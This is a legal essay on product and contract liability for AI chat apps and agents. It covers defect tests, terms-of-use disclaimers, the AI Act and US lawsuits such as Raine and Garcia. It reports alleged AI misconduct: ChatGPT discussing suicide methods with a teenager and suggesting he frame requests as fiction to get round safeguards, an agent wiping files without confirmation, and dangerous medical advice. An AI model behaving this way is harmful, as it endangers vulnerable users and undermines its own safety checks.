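An invented test shows how much the choice matters. Pharmacists and a chat app answer the same 1,000 questions about medicines. The pharmacists get five wrong, each time by misremembering an obscure detail, such as the maximum dose of a rarely prescribed drug. The app gets two wrong, but no pharmacist would make either mistake. It tells a woman on blood thinners that a common painkiller is safe, as in Case A, and it gives a parent the adult dose of a medicine for a baby. Such error rates are hard to measure in practice,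 but this example treats them as exact.

### A careful human

Many people ask a chat app questions they would otherwise take to a pharmacist. If the app makes more dangerous mistakes than the pharmacist, they are worse off for using it. Courts have long made this kind of comparison, judging doctors, pharmacists and accountants by what a careful colleague would have done.

In American law, someone who harms a customer while providing a service is usually liable only for failing to take reasonable care. In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) think that AI agents resemble services more closely as they become more autonomous, so a negligence rule may suit them better than strict product liability. They acknowledge that many scholars prefer strict liability because AI systems are opaque. The Directive also conflicts with a negligence rule,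 since it requires a claimant to prove something about the product and not about anyone's conduct.

The main objection to comparing machines with people is that they fail differently. In *Robot Liability* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2018), Wagner calls the "human driver test" for self-driving cars inadequate. Algorithms outperform people in many ways, but the accidents they still cause are ones that human drivers would avoid. A court that asked whether a careful driver would have prevented each accident would often find the car defective, even if the car had avoided many other accidents that a person would have caused.

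Wagner would therefore judge the system as a whole, because one algorithm controls every car in the fleet. The test would be whether the fleet causes too many accidents, not whether a person would have avoided a particular one. The American scholar Mark Geistfeld proposed a similar focus on average performance in 2017. The same argument applies to chat apps. A provider cannot correct one answer in isolation, since retraining the model may remove one kind of mistake and introduce another. If people asked the app ten million medicine questions in a year, it would give 20,000 wrong answers where pharmacists would give 50,000. A rule that made the provider pay for every error a pharmacist would not have made, and gave it no credit for the pharmacists' errors it avoided, could push it towards a model that makes more mistakes, but of the kind pharmacists make.

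The woman on blood thinners can reply that this average doesn't help her, because the app spared other people from a pharmacist's mistake, whereas a pharmacist would have warned her. Bertolini argues more generally that some harm will occur despite careful design and investment in safety, and that the injured person should not have to bear its cost. He adds that few people sued under the 1985 directive and even fewer won. But he uses these points to argue for liability even without a defect, and under the Directive she still has to prove one.

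A court could take both arguments seriously by judging the whole system on a narrower set of questions. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 questions were about combining blood thinners with painkillers. The pharmacists answered all 20 correctly and the app got one wrong, an error rate of 5 per cent on a subject where careful professionals make almost no mistakes. The court would still be judging the system's record rather than a single error, and the provider could have discovered the weakness by testing. A claimant could choose a group of questions afterwards to fit her own accident, so a court could accept only groups that a careful tester would have chosen beforehand.

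The court also has to decide which human to compare a general-purpose model with. A pharmacist is the obvious choice for medicines and an accountant for tax. The provider may object that a user at midnight had no pharmacist to ask and would otherwise have searched the web or taken the tablets without advice. That is a fair point about the app's benefits but a weak one about the safety people may expect, because a confident wrong answer can lead someone to take a risk she would otherwise have avoided.

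### Other models on the market

Comparing the app with its rivals solves the problem of comparing different kinds of errors, because other language models work similarly and tend to fail in similar ways. Their results therefore show what providers can achieve with the technology available at the time. A court-appointed expert could put the same questions to several apps and compare the answers.

The benchmark is hard to choose. If it is the best model available, every other model is defective, and a new release could make last month's leader defective too. Using the average model instead would let a careless industry set its own standard. The Law Commissions had this worry about new cars with oil leaks.

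Article 7(3) of the Directive rules out the harsher of these benchmarks, because it says a product is not defective solely because a better one is already on the market or arrives later. The equivalent rule in the 1985 directive covered only later products. Recital 35 (Council of the EU, 2024) gives the reasons as consumer choice, innovation, research and easy access to new technologies. Without the rule, a company that released a safer model would create evidence against all its competitors. Providers might also withdraw small, cheap models that run on a phone, because a large model in a data centre would nearly always answer better.

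The rule also covers a provider's own improvements. If an updated app makes fewer mistakes, the update does not in itself prove that the old version was defective. If it did, providers would have a reason to delay improvements. A claimant can still rely on the separate rule that makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by missing safety updates. So releasing a generally more capable model in June does not in itself prove that a provider's May model was defective, but a provider that knew in March about the error with blood thinners and did not correct it until June is in a much weaker position.

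Article 7(3) prevents a court from finding a product defective for the "sole reason" that a better one exists, but a claimant can still use rival products as evidence. If five competing apps all warn people on blood thinners about common painkillers, the provider of a sixth app that doesn't can hardly argue that the danger was obscure or that no app could recognise it. The rivals' answers also indicate what the public may expect from an app of this kind. But if the best rival got one of the 1,000 questions wrong and this app got two, a court could not find a defect on that difference alone.

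Comparisons with rivals also go out of date quickly. The European Law Institute expects courts to find it particularly hard to set the threshold for legitimate expectations while the technology is advancing fast. A court would compare a chat app that stays under its provider's control with the models available when the harm occurred, but several newer generations may have replaced them by the time of the trial.

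### A feasible safer design

The risk-utility test compares a product with another version the manufacturer could have made. A design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and claimants usually show this by pointing to a safer design. American courts developed the test in response to a change in the cases before them. According to *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024), most product claims in the mid-1960s concerned manufacturing defects, such as a bottle that exploded because of a hairline crack. Courts could apply the consumer-expectations test, which asks what an ordinary consumer expected, because everyone expects bottles not to explode.

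Later claimants increasingly challenged the design itself, and courts began asking juries to weigh a design's benefits against its risks. In 1998, the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law by legal scholars, required the claimant to identify a reasonable alternative design that kept the product's benefits while reducing its risks. Sharkey notes that few states have adopted this strict requirement, but that most courts now use some form of risk-utility test for designs.

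The test's great advantage is that it concerns something the provider can change. It also forces a court to count what a precaution would cost users as well as what it would save them. Suppose the provider could add a second program that checks every medicine answer against a database of drug interactions. The check costs one cent per question and catches one of the app's two errors in 1,000. Suppose also that one wrong answer in 200 leads to an injury, and that the average injury costs €10,000. The check then prevents harm worth, on average:

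1/1,000 × 1/200 × €10,000 = €0.05 per question

Since five cents is more than one cent, the provider should have added the check, and the app is defective without it. If the check cost ten cents per question, the app would not be defective for lacking it. The calculation must also include good answers that the check blocks by mistake. If it blocks three in every 1,000 and each is worth €2 to the user, the loss is 0.6 cents per question and the check is still worthwhile. Above about €13 per lost answer, the check does more harm than good.

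Real cases rarely offer figures this clear, and a claimant may not be able to produce them. She can describe an extra check or filter, but if the harm came from how the provider trained the model, neither side can be sure how a differently trained model would have answered. *Operational Agency* proposes examining an AI system's safety architecture as a proxy for the standard of care. This would direct a court to the safeguards around the model, where alternatives are easier to identify. The test also works badly if no safer design exists, because a very dangerous app would pass unless the court asked whether its benefits justified selling it at all. Some people object on principle to putting a price on injuries and comparing it with a provider's costs.

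#### Airbags and hip implants

Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this kind of reasoning in 2009. A driver had swerved onto the verge to avoid an oncoming car. His car hit potholes, and its side airbags went off without a collision. He suffered a stroke, which he blamed on the airbags. The lower courts dismissed his claim, but the Federal Court of Justice sent the case back for another hearing.

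The judges asked whether the manufacturer could have used a safer design under the state of science and technology when it sold the car, and whether it was reasonable to require one. The misfire alone did not prove a defect. Whether a safer design was reasonable depended on the size of the danger, the cost of the alternative and its effect on the product's usefulness. A threat to life or health justifies more expensive precautions. If a manufacturer cannot avoid a danger, it has to consider whether the benefits justify selling the product at all. This reasoning suits a safety device that occasionally causes the kind of injury it is meant to prevent. An app that gives mostly good medical answers, but some bad ones, raises a similar problem.

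The English judge in *Wilkes*, the case of the broken hip implant, thought that a court could, where appropriate, consider how easily the manufacturer could have reduced the risk, along with other circumstances. He did not require every claimant to identify a safer design.

#### Why the Directive leaves the question open

Wagner's *Next Generation EU Product Liability* (2024) reports that France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, has refused to weigh risks and benefits when deciding whether medicines are defective. A company could therefore face different tests for the same drug in France and Germany. The French decisions concern medicines, so French judges might still accept weighing risks and benefits for software.

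The Directive's text supports both sides. It uses the phrase "entitled to expect" but doesn't mention alternative designs or the cost of precautions. Wagner argues that courts still need to weigh both, because the public cannot be entitled to maximum safety, which no useful product could provide, and nobody can define a lesser amount without asking what more safety would cost. He also finds the manufacturer's point of view throughout the rules. Courts ask which uses were foreseeable, don't treat a product as defective merely because a better one exists, and judge it as of the time it left the manufacturer's control. In most countries, a manufacturer can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have discovered at that time.

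<br>

The European Law Institute instead reads the definition as letting a court look at how software behaves without having to compare the code with a hypothetical correct version. The claimant might only have to prove that a risk exists and that people can reasonably expect it not to exist. The Institute urges caution with this reading and concludes that lawyers will go on disputing whether weighing risks and benefits is helpful, or even permitted, until the Court of Justice decides. Jean-Sébastien Borghetti, one of the paper's authors, wrote in 2019 about the difficulty of applying the expectations test to AI.

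The disagreement affects who has to produce which evidence. If German courts keep following the reasoning in the airbag case, the parties will argue about database checks, filters and their costs. A court that followed the Institute's reading could find the app defective without hearing an engineer on the checks or filters, but it would still have to explain why people need not accept the error.

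### No comparison

A court can also ask whether the public has to accept the risk. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), 114 people had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions in England. Doctors knew that roughly 1 to 3 per cent of donated blood carried the virus, but the public did not. For part of the period, the blood service had no test that could identify an infected bag. Mr Justice Burton still held that the public was entitled to expect clean blood. He refused to consider whether the service could have avoided the infections, or at what cost, because the 1985 Directive imposed liability without fault.

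The case for this approach is strong if people face a serious danger they know nothing about. The patients could not protect themselves and had not agreed to the risk, so it seems unfair to make them bear the loss caused by a limit in medical technology. Claimants also don't need to have an expert design a better product.

The same reasoning would only partly help the woman in Case A. A provider can point out that most people now know that chat apps make mistakes, whereas most people in the 1980s didn't know that blood could be infected. She can answer that knowing this is different from knowing that the app may approve a combination every pharmacist would reject. But she can't point to a faulty copy of the app, as one could point to an infected bag of blood, because everyone uses the same app.

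The judge in *Wilkes* disagreed with the decision to exclude avoidability altogether. His objection shows the main weakness of judging without a comparison, which is that a court has no standard to apply. It may demand perfection from a product that cannot be perfect, or follow the judge's own sense of what is tolerable. Two careful judges could reach opposite results on the app's 2 errors in 1,000, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

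The Court of Justice came closest to this approach in *Boston Scientific* (C-503/13), a 2015 ruling on heart devices. Two German patients had received the same type of pacemaker around 2000 (EU Law Radar, *Case C-503/13, Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH*). In 2005 the company warned doctors that a seal might gradually degrade and drain the battery early (Reuters, *EU court rules Boston Scientific must pay pacemaker replacement surgery*, 2015). It offered free replacement devices, but health insurers sued to recover the cost of the operations.

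The Court allowed national judges to treat every pacemaker in the series as defective without examining each one, as recital 30 of the new Directive now also does. *Defective Products* (West, 2015), a barrister's note on the judgment, lists the circumstances the Court considered: the product's intended purpose, its objective characteristics and the needs of its intended users. The Court reasoned that patients who depend on a pacemaker are particularly vulnerable, so they can expect particularly high safety. It traced the lack of safety to the devices' "abnormal potential for damage" (quoted in Sanchez-Graells, *Don't skip a beat*). It mentioned neither the cost of a better seal nor a safer design.

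Lonardo objects that the Court never explained what "abnormal" means. The word implies a normal level of danger, so the Court may have reintroduced a comparison without saying so. The German court had asked about pacemakers with a significantly increased risk of failure, which makes sense only in comparison with the ordinary failure rate of such devices.

The pacemaker ruling doesn't fit chat apps well. A failing pacemaker can kill its owner directly, while a wrong answer about medicines does harm only if the user acts on it. The pacemakers also had a specific faulty part, whereas occasional errors are part of how a language model works. The ruling would be more useful to a claimant who found a specific fault affecting a whole version of an app, such as an update that removed its warnings about drug interactions.

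### The verdicts on the pharmacy test

The app gives better advice than pharmacists overall, but it passes only some of the tests. The table assumes that the best rival model got one question wrong.

| Comparison | What the court looks at | Verdict on the app |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists, whole record | 2 errors against 5 | Not defective |
| Pharmacists, the single error | Whether a pharmacist would have made it | Defective |
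| Pharmacists, questions on blood thinners and painkillers | 1 error in 20 against none | Probably defective |
| Best rival model | 2 errors against 1 | Not defective on that ground alone |
| Safer design | A one-cent check that prevents five cents of harm | Defective |
| No comparison | Whether people must accept a plain yes to a well-known dangerous combination | Probably defective, but hard to predict |

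Article 7(2) requires courts to consider all the circumstances, so they can combine these comparisons. Comparison with a safer design gives the fairest reason for finding this app defective, because it identifies a cheap precaution that the provider left out. The record on blood thinners also supports that finding, and rivals' answers could help show that the precaution was feasible. If no check or retraining could have removed the error, the case would be much closer. A court that followed the airbag ruling's reasoning might then accept the app because its overall record is better, while one that followed *A v National Blood Authority* would probably still compensate the woman.

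For a general-purpose model, each of these verdicts covers only one kind of use. An app might do better than pharmacists on medicines and far worse than electricians on wiring. A man who gets an electric shock after following its instructions could not rely on proof that its medical answers are unsafe, because he has to show that the defect caused his own injury. He would need a new comparison, with different experts, different results from rival products and different possible precautions.

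## Can a provider narrow the purpose by its terms and warnings?

A provider that does not want a court to compare its app with a pharmacist can try to prevent this by telling customers in its terms of use not to rely on the app for medical advice. Most large providers do something like this while advertising the same apps for almost every purpose, so the user gets two conflicting accounts of what the product is for. Which one counts depends on whether the user is a consumer or a business, whether the claim is for a bad bargain or an injury, and where the user lives.

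### What the terms contain

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), individual users outside Europe accept ChatGPT "as is", including any faults they cannot see. OpenAI disclaims all warranties and names merchantability, fitness for a particular purpose and satisfactory quality, so it seeks to exclude the implied terms of both American and British law. Users agree to check output before using it, and not to treat it as their only source of facts or as a substitute for professional advice. They may not use output about a person to make medical, legal, employment, credit or insurance decisions about that person. On a literal reading, the woman in Case A would break this rule by asking about her own tablets and acting on the answer.

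OpenAI also excludes liability for lost profits and lost data. It caps any other liability at $100 or the amount the customer paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. A subscriber paying $20 a month could recover at most $240.

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* apply in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and contain no "as is" clause for consumers. OpenAI promises reasonable skill and care, accepts responsibility for losses that were reasonably foreseeable when the customer signed up, and acknowledges that consumers have rights no contract can remove. The advice about accuracy is the same as in the American version. People who use the app for business are subject to the $100 cap and the exclusion for lost data, and California law governs their contract. Under OpenAI's *Business Terms*, which cover companies that build on its models, customers alone are responsible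 for judging whether output is accurate and suits their use.

Other providers give similar warnings. ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today* quotes xAI asking users not to rely on output as professional advice, and Anthropic warning that Claude's output "may not always be accurate". According to the blog essay *Microsoft Wrote the Perfect Confession*, Google tells users not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal or financial advice.

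These clauses predate most of the products they now cover. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (October 2023) compared the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five supplied their services "as is", disclaimed warranties of quality and accuracy, and excluded most kinds of damages. The institute wanted to show that companies building on these models received no enforceable assurance about them.

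### Microsoft's "entertainment purposes"

The clearest conflict between terms and marketing became public in the spring of 2026, when users noticed that Microsoft's terms described its AI assistant, Copilot, as "for entertainment purposes only" and warned them not to rely on it for important advice (Microsoft, 2025). This wording had been in place since October 2025, and ITPro found that Microsoft had used similar wording since 2023. A spokesperson called the phrase "legacy language" from Copilot's days as a search companion in Bing and promised to change it in the next update. Microsoft also told Windows Latest (2026) that Copilot was for all use cases.

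*Microsoft Wrote the Perfect Confession* rejects the explanation, arguing that lawyers choose every word of such terms with a court in mind. It contrasts the entertainment label with the $30 per user that large companies pay each month for Copilot. That comparison mixes two products, because the terms exclude the business version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, unless Microsoft applies them to a particular app. But the label also contradicts other parts of the consumer terms, which describe Copilot as a "personal AI companion", explain how people can shop through it, and make users "solely responsible" for any tasks they ask it to carry out.

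The essay's distinction between two kinds of warning is stronger. Some warnings help people use a product safely, such as a note that the app often misses interactions between medicines. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to supply information of this kind. The entertainment label does not help anyone decide which answers to check, and only helps the provider argue later that the user should not have relied on any of them.

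Microsoft's wording may also have weakened its position in Europe, because a trader's public statements count under the Digital Content Directive. A consumer who signed up afterwards could quote "all use cases" as evidence of what Copilot is for.

### When a consumer's contract can lower the standard

In the EU, a consumer keeps her right to a service fit for normal purposes unless the provider meets the conditions in Article 8(5) of the Digital Content Directive. The provider must have "specifically informed" her that "a particular characteristic" of the service fell short of the normal standard, and she must have "expressly and separately accepted" that shortfall when she concluded the contract. Mantrov, Kārkliņš and colleagues (2022) analyse these conditions in detail in *Deviation from Objective Requirements for Conformity With a Contract of Digital Content* and note that the provider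 will generally have to prove that it met them.

On their reading, the trader must tell the consumer directly about the shortfall. A link to the terms is not enough, even if the consumer has learned about the problem elsewhere. Under the EU's 1999 directive on consumer sales, a buyer lost her claim if she could not reasonably have been unaware of a fault, but the Digital Content Directive has no such rule. So a provider cannot defend a wrong tax answer by arguing that everybody knows chat apps make mistakes, even if that is true.

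Mantrov and colleagues also reject "as is" clauses, because they do not link the consumer's acceptance to any particular shortfall. Signing up under a notice that doing so means accepting the terms is not enough either, and neither is a box that the trader has already ticked. The consumer must deliberately accept the shortfall itself, for example by ticking a box or pressing a button, as recital 49 of the Digital Content Directive suggests. Mantrov and colleagues worry that these examples may encourage traders to treat the procedure as a formality.

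A provider could ask consumers to tick a single box at sign-up that reads "I accept that answers may be inaccurate". It would argue that accuracy is a characteristic of a chat app and that the consumer has separately accepted the shortfall. But Mantrov and colleagues would reject a clause that excuses a program's incompatibility with any existing device, because the consumer cannot tell what she is giving up. This warning has the same defect. It covers limericks and tax returns alike, and the consumer cannot tell from it how often either will be wrong.

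A box that met the conditions might read: "This app's answers about tax on foreign income are less reliable than you could normally expect." The retired man who asked how to declare his foreign dividends could then have hired an accountant or chosen another app. To write that sentence, the provider would have to test its app on foreign tax and publish the bad result. It would need another box for each weak subject, and few customers would read them all if there were many. The usual line below the chat window, advising users to check important information, cannot meet the conditions because it appears after the consumer has concluded the contract.

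Article 8(5) also affects only the normal standard of quality. According to Mantrov and colleagues, the trader cannot use it to change the remedies or shift the burden of proof. It does not override a promise the trader made.

Under section 47 of the British Consumer Rights Act, a term that excludes the trader's liability for unsatisfactory or unfit digital content does not bind a consumer. But the duty to supply content of satisfactory quality does not cover a fault that the trader "specifically" drew to the consumer's attention before the contract. The consumer does not have to accept the fault separately, so a clear sentence on the checkout page might be enough. A general warning about mistakes would probably not be specific enough. Even a specific warning affects only the duty of satisfactory quality, so a consumer who had told the provider what she wanted the app for could still rely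 on the separate duty of fitness for a particular purpose.

### When a business signs the terms

British businesses have less protection. Under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a supplier can limit its liability to another business if the limit is reasonable. EM Law expects specific, carefully drafted disclaimers to pass this test more often than general ones, and says a court may find a general disclaimer too vague to cover what went wrong. For example, a supplier that does not promise virus-free software might still be liable for a devastating virus it could easily have avoided.

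The court applied the test in *St Albans v ICL*, a 1996 case about faulty tax software. ICL's standard terms capped its liability at £100,000, far less than the council's loss. The trial judge found the cap unreasonable, partly because ICL was a large company in a strong bargaining position and had £50 million of insurance. The design company in Case D could make similar arguments against a cap of $100 or a year's fees. A provider would reply that ICL knew what its software had to do, whereas a provider cannot insure against every use millions of customers might make of a cheap app.

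The company might not be able to make this argument, because its contract may choose California law, as OpenAI's European terms do for business users. The 1977 Act still applies if the supplier imposed that choice mainly to avoid the Act, but an American provider can say that it simply prefers the law of its home state.

In the United States, the words "as is" normally remove every implied warranty under the Uniform Commercial Code. A written disclaimer of merchantability must use that word and be conspicuous, which is why American terms print the clause in capital letters. If a court treated a chat subscription as a service, there would be even fewer implied promises to remove. Case D would probably fail on the terms alone, unless the company could prove that someone at the provider had promised competent tax answers.

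The Code is stricter about terms that limit compensation for personal injury caused by consumer goods. It presumes that such terms are unconscionable, meaning too unfair for a court to enforce. Some states also restrict disclaimers in consumer sales, as OpenAI acknowledges in its terms.

### Warnings and defects under the Directive

An injured person's claim does not depend on the contract. Article 15 of the Directive requires member states to ensure that no contract term limits or excludes liability towards the injured person. The woman in Case A can therefore ignore the $100 cap, and the man in Case B can ignore the clause that makes him solely responsible for what the agent does. The flatmate whose files the agent wiped never agreed to any terms.

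Terms and warnings can still affect whether the product is defective. Article 7(2)(a) requires courts to consider a product's presentation, including its instructions and labelling. Under Recital 31, however, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer cannot avoid liability just by listing every conceivable side effect.

The two rules are hard to separate. A court can disregard the warning only if the product is "otherwise defective", but the warning is part of the presentation the court uses to decide whether the product is defective. One solution is to ask whether the provider could reasonably have removed the danger. Nobody can make a sharp knife that does not cut, so a warning to keep it away from children is part of what makes selling it acceptable. If a cheap database check would have caught the wrong answer in Case A, a notice that answers may be wrong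 is a poor substitute. French courts, which resist weighing risks and benefits for medicines, might not reason this way, but they could reach the same result by asking what the public may expect once it has read the notice.

The content of the warning matters too. The provider in Case A advises users to check important answers, but does not tell them which answers are unreliable. A user who followed that advice would have to take every medical question to a pharmacist, and would then have no reason to ask the app. A warning that people on blood thinners should not take common painkillers without asking a pharmacist would have protected the user in Case A, but an app that gave her that warning would have answered her question correctly.

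In Case B, the agent could warn the man while he can still avoid the danger. Before deleting anything, it could show him a list of the folders, tell him that no other copy exists, and wait for his approval. If he approved the deletion without looking, a court could reduce his compensation for his own carelessness. A warning in terms he accepted two years earlier would help the provider much less, because the provider can predict that hardly anyone will remember it.

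A provider can narrow the purpose far more convincingly by changing what the app does than by changing its terms. If the app refused to discuss individual prescriptions and sent people to a pharmacist, few would use it for prescription advice, and the provider could show that it had acted on its own terms. It would also lose customers who want medical answers, including the many who would have received good ones. A provider that forbids the use in its terms but still answers the questions keeps those customers, and courts have reason to give the prohibition little weight.

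### The AI Act's intended purpose

A provider's own statements have more effect under the AI Act. The Act imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, and a system usually counts as high-risk because its provider intends it for a listed use, such as ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers. Article 3(12) defines the intended use by what the provider states, and misuse falls outside it by definition, even if the provider could foresee it.

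The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment in May, would make it difficult for a provider of a general chat app to escape the high-risk rules with one sentence in its terms. If a provider presents its system as useful in a wide range of contexts and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the system's intended purpose as including those uses, especially where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable.

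An exclusion in the terms is also insufficient if the provider's examples, overall presentation or product positioning promote the excluded use. Providers must describe any limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all their materials. OpenAI's ban on using output for employment and credit decisions is concrete enough, but it would lose its effect if the company's website showed a recruiter using ChatGPT to rank applicants.

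The result is less clear if a company never mentions recruitment in its advertising but promotes the app for everything. The company could argue that it has excluded recruitment and done nothing to encourage it. A regulator could reply that "everything" includes recruitment. The draft supports both arguments, though its requirement that all materials be consistent favours the regulator.

Under the Commission's approach, a provider that leaves the purpose open takes on more duties. Under the particular-purpose rule in sales law, by contrast, the broader the purpose a buyer discloses, the less the seller has to supply. The Commission's approach gives providers a reason to state what their products are not for and to keep their marketing consistent with that. It might also subject every general chat app to rules meant for recruitment software, since almost any capable model can rank applicants.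 A provider can avoid this by honestly excluding that use, but customers could still rank applicants with its app.

The European Commission notes that its guidelines are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules, which will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products that already need outside safety checks, such as machinery, from 2 August 2028. The Act's classification doesn't settle a claim under the Directive, where courts consider foreseeable uses as well as intended ones. A provider could keep its app out of the high-risk class and still have to compensate someone who used it in a way its terms forbid.

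### The argument in American courts

American judges have begun to decide how much weight such terms carry. OpenAI's warnings helped it win *Walters v. OpenAI* in a Georgia court in May 2025. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, and the summary falsely said that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. *Microsoft Wrote the Perfect Confession* lists three independent grounds for the ruling: a reasonable reader would not have taken the text as fact, Walters had not shown fault, and he admitted that he had suffered no damage. The warnings supported the first ground. They matter more in defamation than in injury cases, because defamation depends on what a reader would believe, and a warning may make the reader doubt the text.

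Whether a provider's terms can limit its liability for injuries depends largely on whether the chatbot is a product. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American law, disclaimers and waivers do not bar an otherwise valid product liability claim for harm to people. If the chatbot is a service, the provider can rely more heavily on its contract.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested this question. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for conversations with fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. She alleged that the app had drawn him into a harmful emotional dependence. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about ideas or expressions in the conversations.

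If that line applies, a claimant in Case A would have to challenge something in the app's design, such as a missing check on drug interactions, because the wrong answer about painkillers is part of a conversation. The European Law Institute instead treats text the software composes as part of how the software operates.

The judge ruled at an early stage, when a court assumes that the alleged facts are true, so the ruling did not establish that the app was defective or had caused the boy's death. In January 2026, the company, its founders and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with her and several other families, so no jury considered those questions. Other courts may follow the judge's reasoning, but they do not have to.

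#### Raine and the misuse defence

*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns the effect of the terms more directly. Adam Raine was 16 when he killed himself in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. In its answer to the lawsuit in November 2025, OpenAI denied that it had caused his death and blamed, among other things, his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of the product. It argued that he had broken its terms by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission, discussing self-harm and getting around its safety measures. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

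These are one side's arguments, not findings. In California, where the parents sued, the standard jury instructions let a manufacturer escape liability for misuse only if the misuse was too extraordinary to be reasonably foreseeable and should count as the sole cause of the harm. A ban in the terms does not prove either point. It may even help the parents, because a company that forbids conversations about self-harm evidently expects some users to have them.

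OpenAI's argument about safety measures is stronger, since a user who deliberately defeats a safeguard shares responsibility for what follows. The parents allege, however, that ChatGPT suggested presenting such requests as material for a story. If they prove that, OpenAI would be blaming the boy for using a method he learned from its own product. The age rule is also a limited defence, because OpenAI admits users from the age of 13 with a parent's permission, so it expects teenagers and knows that some will not ask for permission.

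The misuse defence would be weaker in a suit filed in October 2026 over the death of Mathias Habib, who was 15. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) allege that ChatGPT led him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations and convinced him that death was freedom. OpenAI's terms don't prohibit asking about philosophy. Garrett Works, who filed a separate suit on the same day, alleges that ChatGPT caused him to suffer psychosis. His lawyers say he wanted an authoritative source of information, a kind of reliance that OpenAI's terms discourage. Tech Justice Law expects both suits to join a coordinated group in San Francisco called the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*.

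A Florida pastor's suit resembles Case C. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. OpenAI can point to its rule against using ChatGPT in place of professional advice. Even if the rule does not defeat the claim, a jury could use it to assign him part of the blame.

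#### A shooting and eight states

In another case, a woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn. This defence differs from misuse because it depends on what OpenAI could have known, not on what its terms forbade. But the company tells European users that it uses automated systems and human reviewers to find violations of its terms. The more closely a provider monitors conversations to enforce its terms, the harder it is to argue that it could not have seen a dangerous one.

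The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026, with the same outside lawyers and long identical passages in their complaints. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main allegation is that the company made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. The states also dispute its description of ChatGPT as generally trustworthy and reliable. Their examples of harm include encouragement of violence and suicide, dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice and agents that act against the user's intentions.

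Because these claims concern what OpenAI told the public, the states can pursue them without first proving that ChatGPT is a product or that a particular error makes it defective. They can also use wrong tax advice as an example, although Case D falls outside the Directive. OpenAI could answer that it disclosed the limits in its terms, but American consumer protection law generally does not let a company correct a misleading advertisement in the fine print. The states could then use a warning not to trust the output as evidence that the company doubted its own advertising.

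All of this is still only alleged. Florida filed a similar suit in June, and Bernard and Hendrix expect many of the same claims to proceed in parallel in nine state courts. Those courts could reach different conclusions about the same advertisements, and a settlement like the one in *Garcia* would again leave the effect of the terms undecided.

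## Who is liable when another company gives the model its purpose?

The lawsuits against OpenAI concern its own app. But many people use a general-purpose model inside a product that another company, the integrator, built and named. The integrator gives the model its purpose. In Case C, the start-up had told the provider about its symptom app, which then mistook a patient's chest pain for indigestion. The patient, who had a heart attack, cannot tell whether the provider's work or the start-up's produced the answer.

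### Two manufacturers

The start-up is easier to hold liable. Under the Directive, a manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has one made, or puts its own name on it. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) applies this to AI agents and concludes that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable for injuries caused by the agent's defects, even if the company was not at fault. The start-up cannot avoid liability by proving that the error came from the model, because Article 8(1) makes it liable for defective components that it integrated.

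Article 8(1)(b) also makes the provider liable if its model was defective, was integrated into the app within the control of the app's manufacturer, and made the app defective. Control is easy to show because the start-up itself connected the model. The start-up would have lacked control if the patient had linked the app to a different model through a plug-in the start-up never approved. Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it.

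If both companies are liable, Article 12 lets the patient claim the whole amount from either. If his damages were €300,000, he could collect all of it from the provider, even if the start-up had made most of the mistakes.

That choice matters because many integrators are small or short-lived. In October, Harrison Dupré reported that Character.AI, the chatbot company sued over the deaths of several minors, was bankrupt (*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, 2026). If the start-up in Case C also went bankrupt and the provider was not liable, the patient would depend on a national compensation scheme, which Article 8(5) allows but does not require.

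If the provider is outside the EU, the patient can sue its importer or its authorised representative, a person or company in the EU with a written mandate to act for it. The AI Act requires most providers of general-purpose models outside the EU to appoint a representative, but a court would have to confirm that an appointment under that Act also counts under the Directive.

### The integrator's design

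The provider is not liable under Article 11(1)(f) if it proves that the app's defect is attributable to the app's design or to instructions the start-up gave the provider. For example, if a factory orders bolts of a particular steel that turns out to be too soft for its crane, the factory should bear the loss because the bolt maker delivered what was ordered.

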